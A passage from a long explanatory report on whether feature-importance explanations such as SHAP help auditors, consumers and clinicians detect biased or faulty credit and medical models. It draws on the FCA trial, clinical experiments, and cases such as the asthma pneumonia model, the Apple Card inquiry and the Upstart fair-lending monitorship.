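Here the rates are 0.7 and 0.3. US analysts often divide the lower rate by the higher to get the adverse impact ratio, which is 0.43 here and would be 1 under parity. The auditor can calculate all of this without an explanation tool. Deciding whether the lender can justify the gap requires more information, especially who repaid and whether another model would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap.

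Once the auditor has the group data, SHAP can help to locate the source. The average share of district is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = +20 points in group A and −20 points in group B. The difference is 40 points, the whole gap. This works for any number of features, since each person's shares add up to their prediction minus the same average:

$$\sum_i\left(\bar\phi_i^{A}-\bar\phi_i^{B}\right)=\bar f^{A}-\bar f^{B},$$

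where the bars denote averages within each group. Group membership still gets zero, which is now informative, because it shows that the gap arises through another feature.

Two of the 11 methods in the disparate-impact part of the FinRegLab tests used this calculation. Each method produced a list of the ten features it ranked as contributing most to the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The team then reweighted the data so that a listed feature had the same distribution in both groups, and measured how much the adverse impact ratio improved. Methods that combined a feature's importance with its link to group membership beat randomly chosen features about 90% of the time or more. Three methods that did not use importance scores beat them 19% of the time. On the boosted-tree model, equalising one listed feature raised the ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with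 0.04 for a random feature. On the complex models, the best methods agreed on almost six of the ten features.

The results of the other test were worse. When the team changed all ten listed features in the direction that should have helped minority applicants, only 4% of the answers for the boosted-tree model improved the approval ratio, which fell on average from 0.63 to 0.51, though 68% narrowed the gap in average scores. Blattner and colleagues explain that in such a model the same feature can raise predicted risk for some people and lower it for others. The reweighting test also shifts everything correlated with the listed feature, so its result combines the effects of many features. A listed feature is a good clue to where a disparity comes from, but it doesn't reliably show what would happen if the lender changed that feature.

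Some proxies for group membership are combinations of features, so no single column in the data represents them. For example, two features might each be equally common in both groups while a particular combination of them is common in only one. FinRegLab notes that existing tools can score individual inputs but cannot directly identify such combinations inside a complex model. Counting approvals by group would still reveal their effect.

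Finding the source of a gap between groups also did less to close it than lenders have traditionally assumed. When the researchers followed companies' advice to drop the features most responsible for the gap, the models lost accuracy and became little or no fairer. When a model has hundreds of overlapping features, the remaining ones can carry the same information. Automated searches did much better. One, joint optimisation, trains the model to reduce both prediction errors and the gap, and varying the weight on the gap produces a range of models to choose from. Another generated alternatives without group data, but still required those data afterwards to identify the fairer ones.

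## Experiments on how people judge explained decisions

An accurate explanation improves oversight only if the people who read it make better decisions. Researchers test this by showing people a model's decisions, some of them wrong, and counting how many errors they catch with different explanations or none. In most of these experiments, explanations made people more confident or more willing to agree with the model, but did little to help them catch its mistakes. People tended to do better when they could check the explanation against something else, such as their own records or the original X-ray.

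### The Financial Conduct Authority's trial

The most direct evidence on credit comes from a randomised trial by staff at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's consumer lending regulator, and two University of Warwick researchers. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed them the same five made-up credit applications, each with an algorithm's decision. Participants had to imagine they were the applicant, treat the profile as correct, and accept or challenge the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for every right answer.

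The algorithm was a decision tree that the researchers had built from credit files to predict missed payments over the next 12 months. It correctly approved one applicant and correctly refused another. The other three decisions were wrongful refusals with different causes:

- The algorithm's data showed a debt collection account against the applicant, but the applicant's profile showed that there was none.
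- The algorithm relied entirely on the number of debt collection accounts opened against the applicant in the past two years. It ignored an income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using only 11% of their available credit.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant features, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including items it did not use, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The feature-importance group saw only the features the algorithm considered, how important each one was, and whether it made approval more or less likely. The third group saw a combined explanation, which added sources and averages to the feature-importance list. The fourth group saw the combined explanation and the exact rule behind the decision.

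The table gives the percentage for the comparison group and the difference in percentage points for each of the others.

| | Available data only | Feature importance | Combined | Combined, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
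| Refusal based on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Feature importance made people slightly better at noticing the wrong data but worse at noticing the two faults in the algorithm's logic. Only about 40% of those who saw it challenged the refusal of the applicant who earned £280,000. Yet 78% of them felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% of those who saw only the data.

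When the researchers asked which feature mattered most, about 85% of the feature-importance group answered correctly, against 67% of the comparison group. Slightly fewer of them understood the algorithm's role, which was to flag risky applications for a person to review. A lender that tested the explanation by asking customers which features mattered would have judged it a success.

The overall fall of 3 points is an equally weighted average of five cases that the researchers chose, so it depends on their choice. If wrong data had been the only kind of error, the feature-importance group would have been about 1 point ahead. The results for each kind of error are more useful than the average, because nobody knows how often each kind occurs among real refusals.

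The results for the decision rule are a problem for sceptics who prefer interpretable models. Decision trees are interpretable, yet the participants who saw the relevant rule did worst of all. Adding the rule to the combined explanation cut the share who noticed the overreliance on one feature from 71% to 59%. A trained validator with the whole tree might still find faults that would be hidden in a black box, but the trial gives no reason to expect ordinary borrowers to do so.

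### Why the list helped with one error and not the others

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, though they did not design the trial to test either. One is that false entries were easier to spot in the feature-importance list because it was shorter than the full table of data. They cite an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which more information made it harder for people to detect a model's mistakes. If this is the reason, the benefit could disappear with a model that uses many more features, unless the lender shows only the top few.

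The other hypothesis concerns what Belton and colleagues call confirmatory information. A person who reads how the algorithm works may check whether it followed its logic and forget to ask whether that logic was sound. The algorithm that relied on debt collection accounts had followed its logic perfectly. The results for the rule fit this hypothesis, since stating the logic more explicitly made people less likely to question it.

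People may also agree more readily with any decision that comes with an explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports this kind of pattern for AI advice explained in ordinary language. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice.

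A general tendency to agree could explain part of the FCA results, but not all of them, because the feature-importance group challenged the wrong data slightly more often than the comparison group did. The trial could hardly have detected more agreement with the correct refusal, because 94% of the comparison group already accepted it.

Every group in the trial received some information, because Belton and colleagues thought they would learn little from asking people to judge a decision with no idea how the lender had made it. The trial therefore compares a feature list with a table of data. It does not show whether either is better than a refusal with no information, so it does not test the sceptics' claim that a feature list is worse than nothing.

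The researchers also used tables throughout, to avoid testing people's ability to read charts, but SHAP values usually appear as charts. The algorithm was much simpler than a boosted-tree model. Someone who has just been refused a real loan may look harder for a mistake than a member of an online panel.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested professionals instead of consumers in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They used each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's respiratory failure.

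The clinicians worked without AI on two cases. On six more, they saw a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better, which is consistent with heatmaps recovering more than half of the lost accuracy, but not all of it.

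The heatmaps for the age-based model highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Unlike many of the tools that Adebayo and colleagues tested, these heatmaps revealed the misleading cue to someone who knew how to read them, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour attributes this to the difficulty of working out what an explanation means. A patch of colour over a collarbone shows where the model found its evidence, but the clinician has to guess that the model was estimating the patient's age.

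The result is also relevant to the FDA's exemption for decision-support software. The trial used image software, which the exemption does not cover, but it shows that clinicians who can see the basis for a prediction may still not recognise that the basis is bad.

### Feature importance in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with explanations closer to those used in lending, which rank columns in a table rather than colour an X-ray. The researchers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, a doctor saw the patient's details alone or with one of three additions: the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI system's suggested doses,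 or those suggested doses with a simple feature-importance explanation.

The AI suggestions shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without them, and by 85 ml an hour when they came with an explanation. The feature list therefore did not make the advice more persuasive, which is evidence against the fear that such lists make people accept whatever a model recommends. The doctors may already have been following the advice as far as they were willing to, and several commented that the features did not seem physiologically plausible.

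Nobody knows the best dose for patients like these, so the experiment measured influence rather than mistakes. The same group studied mistakes in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, where an experimenter played the nurse. The AI system was fictitious. The researchers wrote all its advice, which included a dangerous dose for two of the six patients.

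The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They did much better than the clinicians in the Michigan trial, probably because extreme doses are easier to recognise than a model's hidden reliance on age. The doctors had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice.

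The screen always showed explanations, including a list of the five most important features, so the experiment cannot show how the doctors would have done without them. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that the explanations had little influence. The doctors looked at the AI recommendation 37% more often when it was unsafe, but they paid no extra attention to the explanations and did not look at the patient's chart or monitor more often. They seem to have relied on what they already knew about safe doses, which would not help them catch an error that looks medically reasonable.

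### Small gains with a good model

Several smaller studies compared clinicians' work without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians choose insulin doses. The explanations were based on a relative of SHAP that also scores pairs of features. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their explanations were heatmaps and similar images from the model's training data. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with and without heatmaps.

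| Task and measure | Without AI | AI advice | AI advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Fetal age, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In all three studies, clinicians did slightly better with the explanation than with the advice alone, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The Michigan clinicians also did slightly better with heatmaps when the model was accurate. Explanations may therefore help slightly when the model is good, but studies with eight or ten clinicians are too small to confirm this. Practice could also account for some of the improvement in the three smaller studies, because the clinicians had already done the task twice before they saw the explanation.

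Averages can also hide large differences between people. When Nicolson and colleagues added explanations, one participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so participants in this task could improve mainly by trusting it more.

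An explanation that makes people agree with a model more often will improve their results if the model is better than they are, and worsen them if it is worse. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports the highest diagnostic accuracy when AI advice came with marks on the image, with considerable gains for doctors who were not specialists in the task. This is good evidence that explanations can help people accept sound advice, but all the advice in the study was correct, so it did not test whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

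### Explanations that look right

Whether an explanation exposes a mistake depends partly on whether the explanation itself looks wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, had experienced radiologists judge how correct each explanation was and divided the explanations into four kinds. If the advice is wrong, a poor explanation is "revealing" and a good one is "misleading". If the advice is right, a poor explanation is "confusing" and a good one is "convincing". A tool that always produces medically sensible explanations would be a bad choice for a hospital that wants its doctors to catch errors, because it would never produce a revealing one.

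Three specialists reviewed the explanations from He and colleagues' insulin tool, and the team added constraints until the specialists agreed that the explanations fitted medical common sense. The constraints changed how the explanations were calculated but not the underlying model. On a set of test cases, the overlap between the tool's ten most important items and the ones experts picked rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

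In one of their examples, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original tool, this combination lowered the model's recommended dose. That makes no medical sense, so the researchers treated it as an error in the explanation, and the constrained tool showed the opposite effect. The change corrected the explanation if the original result was a calculation error, but if the model really did recommend less insulin in that situation, the change removed a warning that a doctor would have needed.

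The clinicians in this study did respond to the content of explanations. In ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with false ones, made by shuffling the features and their contributions. The explanations then raised a combined score of accuracy and confidence by less, and sometimes lowered it, especially for junior doctors. This gives hospitals a reason to insist on accurate explanations, since a company could mislead inexperienced staff by supplying bad ones.

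### Confidence, trust and preference

Researchers and companies often evaluate explanations by asking people whether they find them useful or trust the system more, but the answers are a poor guide to what people do. In the sepsis experiment, doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely than the others to follow the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that such ratings are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts. Nicolson and colleagues, by contrast, found that the participants who called the explanations helpful were generally the ones who improved. That is weak evidence for relying on ratings, because there were only ten participants and they answered after finishing the task.

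In the FCA trial, confidence rose while accuracy fell. In the insulin study, average confidence on a ten-point scale rose from 7.79 with plain AI advice to 8.49 with explanations, although the gain in accuracy was uncertain. Higher confidence is welcome if a clinician has good reason for it, but it can lead an overseer to seek fewer second opinions and raise fewer challenges.

The format of an explanation can matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers took format into account, and what remained suggested that people preferred text to charts. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted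 advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or the result alone. A company could therefore make people more likely to accept its model's advice by writing better explanations, whatever the quality of the model.

High agreement is also ambiguous, because people should agree with a model that is usually right. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians agreed with a model's predictions about 86% of the time, which the paper interprets as a sign of over-reliance. The stronger evidence is that they also followed predictions that were wrong. The wrongly predicted cases seemed to be the harder ones, in which people have less knowledge of their own to rely on.

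In that small group, clinicians with more experience complied more. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues with a different result. Explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI system uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Expertise probably helps when experts can see the error for themselves, as the intensive-care doctors could with an extreme dose.

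### When explanations help people catch errors

In the FCA trial, feature importance made only one of the three errors easier to catch, the one participants could verify by comparing the algorithm's data with the applicant's true record. To catch the other two, they had to judge for themselves what makes someone creditworthy, and the list of features did not help them do that.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, designed explanations to help people check an AI system's advice. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The system gave advice on 24 images and was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card that listed the region of the X-ray to inspect and the signs to look for. The card gave no heatmap, confidence score or further opinion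 about the diagnosis.

When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. They also seemed less likely to adopt wrong advice without checking it, though the researchers treat that finding as exploratory. The card was closer to instructions for checking the model's answer. It was not a feature-importance explanation, because it did not describe how the model had reached that answer. The main results concern where people looked, and looking longer at an X-ray does not guarantee the right diagnosis.

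The wider medical literature also contains some positive results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched the AI system's competence. In one of them, clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than clinicians who did not. But the review also lists that study among three in which clinicians sometimes relied on the system too much, particularly when explanations were highly reassuring or time was short.

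Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that the clearest influences on results were the clinician's existing attitude to AI and whether the AI system was correct. Explainability, which many of the same studies examined, had less consistent effects. For a hospital deciding where to spend money, this favours improving the model's accuracy over improving its explanations.

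### Judging whether a decision is fair

People who read explanations may also be asked whether a decision is fair, which is harder to judge than whether it is correct. Belton and colleagues cite a small experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which the type of explanation influenced how fair 160 participants thought a decision was. They also cite Binns and colleagues, who found that people's sense of justice depended less on the style of explanation than on the situation in which the algorithm was used. Both studies measured perceptions, and if the wording of an explanation can change how fair the same decision seems, a lender can make its decisions seem fairer without changing them.

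*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) came closer to an audit. In a small study, participants read explanations of decisions by software that detects hate speech, and rated how far each decision seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. The researchers compared these ratings with a measure of the software's actual bias. The ratings were more accurate when the explanations showed only how strongly each word counted than when they also showed the direction of its effect. FinRegLab's tests of refusal reasons, however, had favoured lists that took direction into account, so a format that suits a search for bias can be wrong for a refusal letter.

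The result may not carry over to lending, because people can judge fairness from a feature list only as far as they recognise what the features stand for. A reader can recognise a word that refers to race, but would not recognise the applicant's district as a proxy for race without knowing who lives there.

### From consumers and clinicians to regulators

None of these experiments tested auditors, bank examiners or supervisors. The credit trial tested consumers, and the medical experiments mostly tested clinicians. A regulator has advantages that these participants lacked. The participant who saw that an applicant earning £280,000 had been refused had to decide from that one case whether the algorithm was wrong. An examiner with the lender's files could find all the high earners the algorithm had refused, or rerun it with different incomes. Hall and colleagues found the flaw in their credit-card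 model in much this way, after SHAP had led them to look at repayment status.

The experiments are most relevant to oversight of individual cases. Loan officers who review an algorithm's refusals with a feature list beside each one, and examiners who sample individual files and read the reasons, are in nearly the same position as the FCA's participants. Professional training may help, but in the Michigan trial heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians working in their own field from a biased model.

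A bank could test its own staff by mixing decisions it knows to be wrong into the officers' normal work, showing explanations to half of the officers, and counting how many errors each half caught. The errors should include faults in the model's logic as well as wrong data, since the FCA trial found opposite effects for the two. The test would also give the bank evidence of effective human oversight once Article 14 of the AI Act applies. A supervisor could test its examiners in the same way.

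Britain's FCA has no rule specifically about explaining AI, but its Consumer Duty requires lenders, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes for customers. The trial shows why those tests should measure the decisions customers make. A lender that asked customers only whether they had enough information would have chosen the explanation with the exact rule, but the customers who saw that explanation made the most mistakes.

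## Documented cases of biased or faulty models and what exposed them

In experiments, researchers know where the errors are because they planted them, but when a hospital or lender builds a model for real use, somebody has to find the fault. In six well-documented cases, people either found one or cleared the model of suspicion. In one case, researchers found the fault by reading a simple model, not by ranking the features of a complex one. In another, a test on new data showed that something was wrong, and explanation tools then helped to identify the fault. In the other four, the evidence was mainly about how the models treated different groups of people.

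### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

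The rule fit the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma was protective, since they were trained on the same data, but nobody found the pattern inside the networks. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them fix it by changing one weight.

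Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a model of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death, each $f_j$ is a graph for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model used only ten pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs and maps. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than boosted trees at 0.849.

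The asthma pattern appeared again. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. Another graph led them to discover that the recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered zero for every normal reading.

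An accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma problem. Other patients from the same hospitals had received the same care, so the model's low-risk ratings for those with asthma were correct. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under normal care. Doctors choosing a patient's treatment need a repaired version. The case is strong evidence that overseers sometimes have to see how a model uses its features.

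Whether a feature-importance explanation of the neural network would have been enough depends on its format. Suppose that one patient in ten has asthma and that asthma lowers the risk score by 0.3. If the model simply adds up its features' effects, SHAP gives asthma a share of −0.27 for each patient who has it and +0.03 for everyone else. A doctor who saw the −0.27 in an asthma patient's explanation would probably object. A global ranking averages the absolute values:

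$$0.1\times 0.27+0.9\times 0.03=0.054.$$

That is a fifth of the effect on the patients in danger, and it has no sign to show the direction. A list of the main reasons for *high* risk would omit asthma.

An interpretable model can still be too large to examine in full. Caruana and colleagues built another such model to predict hospital readmissions, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. They looked at only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. These lists were exact, unlike a post-hoc explanation, but because they showed only terms that raised the risk, they would also have left out a term that wrongly lowered it, such as asthma.

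### X-ray models that learned the wrong cues

Early in the pandemic, dozens of studies presented neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington suspected that the models were using a shortcut, even before running any explanation tool. If all the COVID-19 images come from one dataset and all the others from another, a model can succeed by recognising the dataset. Lee had co-written the paper that introduced SHAP, so the team had no bias against explanations.

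According to the university's Allen School (2021), the team trained models the way the published studies had, then tested them on images held back from the same data and on images that stood in for new hospitals. The models did well on the first set, but their accuracy fell by half on the second. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team audited hundreds of models because chance variation in training can produce different models from the same instructions. They looked for the shortcuts only after they saw performance drop.

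Heatmaps then highlighted the patient's diaphragm, the corners of the image and the text markers for left and right. The models relied on these in addition to the lungs or instead of them. The team also used image-generating neural networks to work out which visual features mattered. They trained further models on the second dataset, which came from a single region and should have contained fewer shortcuts, but those models also did much worse on outside data.

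The outside test showed that the models failed, and the explanations helped show why. A developer repairing the models would need both the test and the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation methods often fail people who do not know what to look for. This case is consistent with that finding, because DeGrave's team already suspected what kind of fault they would find. Text markers are also distinct objects, which a heatmap can highlight.

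Janizek warned that a model may seem to work well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only across many. A doctor who sees one heatmap per patient would therefore struggle to notice them. The researchers could rebuild the models from published methods and data without the developers' help. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

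### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial score that many US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. The score did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

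Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score from the model, and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. A model that predicted their costs correctly therefore underestimated their needs. The researchers found the fault using a hospital's records of scores, race, spending and illness, without examining the model's inner workings.

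An accurate feature ranking would not have revealed this bias. Suppose a hospital spends $2,500 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $2,000 on patients in group B. Its model uses last year's cost to predict next year's and is always right. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, and the average patient costs $6,000.

| | Patient 1, group A | Patient 2, group B | Patient 3, group B |
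|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Predicted and actual cost | $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| SHAP share of last year's cost | +$4,000 | +$4,000 | +$2,000 |
| Gets a place | Yes | Yes | No |

Patient 3 is as ill as Patient 1 but gets no help. All three SHAP explanations are correct, and permutation importance would show that the model depends entirely on last year's cost. But SHAP divides the predicted cost into amounts of money, so the explanations contain no measure of illness to compare with the cost.

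An auditor has to supply one. If $H$ is the number of chronic conditions and $s$ is a particular score, the auditor compares

$$E[H\mid f(x)=s,\ \text{group A}]\quad\text{with}\quad E[H\mid f(x)=s,\ \text{group B}].$$

At a score of $10,000 the figures are 4 and 5, so patients in group B have to be sicker to get the same place. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found no errors in either group. An outcome audit can therefore also miss the fault if the auditor accepts the developer's choice of what to predict.

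Seeing past spending at the top of a feature ranking might have made a doctor suspicious, but a plain statement that the score predicts cost would have raised the same suspicion more directly. Neither would have shown how much sicker the Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that a model trained to predict illness instead of cost would have selected more Black patients.

### The Apple Card inquiry

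In November 2019, a tech entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, which set the credit terms, raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of deliberate or disparate-impact discrimination in the bank's decisions. The Department ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the Department. In every case the bank could name the factors, such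 as credit score, debt, income and missed payments, and the Department found none of them unlawful.

The explanations helped the bank by accounting for many of the complaints. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. But the explanations could not have cleared the bank on their own, because a bank whose model disadvantaged women through a proxy could have given equally lawful reasons.

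The customers had not received these explanations. US law requires a lender to explain a refusal, but not a low limit. The entrepreneur said a customer service agent could not explain the difference. The Department criticised this lack of transparency and a six-month waiting period for appeals, which the bank had already dropped. Better explanations would have spared customers much confusion, though investigators needed other evidence to test for bias.

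The regression compared men and women with similar credit records, so it did not test whether the lender could have used a fairer measure of creditworthiness. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 700, which 60% of men and 45% of women have. Women's approval rate is then 75% of men's. If an analyst controls for the score, the gap disappears because approval depends only on the score, and the analyst has no reason to look for another rule. Yet a rule based partly on rent payments might predict repayment equally well and approve 58% of men and 54% of women, which would raise the ratio to 93%.

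The Department's report does not give overall approval rates for men and women or describe any search for an alternative model. The Department cautions that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, even when a lender uses them lawfully.

### How the monitor audited Upstart

A later audit of the lending platform Upstart deliberately left out such controls. Upstart's machine-learning model prices and approves consumer loans for partner banks, based partly on applicants' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that graduates of colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but in December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, to let an independent monitor test the model's lending outcomes.

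The monitor was a law firm, working with statisticians and machine-learning specialists. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes an outcome audit in enough detail for another auditor to follow:

1. Select the applicants. The firm took people assessed in the first quarter of 2021 who met at least one partner bank's own conditions, so that any gap was mainly due to Upstart's model.
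2. Estimate their groups. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually have no data on race, so the audit used estimates based on surnames and addresses. Someone with an equal chance of being Black or white counted as half a person in each group.
3. Run everyone through the model with the same loan amount and repayment period.
4. Compare approvals by the adverse impact ratio, and interest rates by the standardised mean difference, $(\bar y_{\text{protected}}-\bar y_{\text{control}})/\sigma$, where $\bar y$ is a group's average rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation among all applicants.
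5. Decide which gaps matter. The firm required statistical significance and either an approval ratio below 0.90 or a difference in interest rates above 0.30 standard deviations.

Relman Colfax did not control for credit history at this stage, because the purpose was to decide whether to look for a fairer model. The approval ratio for Black applicants was below the threshold of 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but that gap was too small to cross the threshold, as were the gaps in interest rates for every group. The firm stressed that a gap alone does not show a violation of the law. Upstart described the approval disparity as an industry-wide problem in a statement reported in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

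The results of these audits can depend on what the model is compared with. According to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*, under an earlier arrangement with the CFPB, Upstart compared its model's outcomes with those of a hypothetical traditional model. A model could do well in that comparison by approving more people in every group, yet still approve a smaller share of Black applicants than of white applicants.

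### Why the proxy test found nothing

The monitor also tested whether any of Upstart's features was a proxy for a protected trait. It trained new models to predict each borrower's group from the features, then compared their predictions with guesses based only on group size. The comparison used the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most members of a group without wrongly including many others. The figures for sex and age come from Relman Colfax's third report under the same title (2022).

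| Trait | Guessing from group sizes | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The firm then ranked the features by how much they revealed about the trait, a kind of feature-importance ranking for predicting a person's group instead of their repayment. No feature passed the firm's threshold for race or sex, but several did for age, so the analysts retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without those features. Leaving these features out still reduced accuracy, which suggested that they were useful for more than guessing a borrower's age.

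The model approved noticeably fewer Black applicants even though no feature strongly predicted race. This is possible because a large gap in approval rates requires only a weak link between race and approval. Suppose a model approves 46% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.87. If the groups are the same size, guessing that every approved applicant is white and every refused one is Black would be right only 53% of the time. An overseer who relied on the proxy test would have missed the gap that the outcome audit found.

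The test has other weaknesses. The race data were estimates, which makes it harder for any feature to predict them well. The analysts saw only generic labels for most features, so they could not spot a suspicious name among these in the ranking. Like FinRegLab, the monitor warned that it could not detect proxies that form when features combine inside the model. It suggested that Upstart keep weighing this risk, and the option of a more interpretable model, against the benefits of the existing one.

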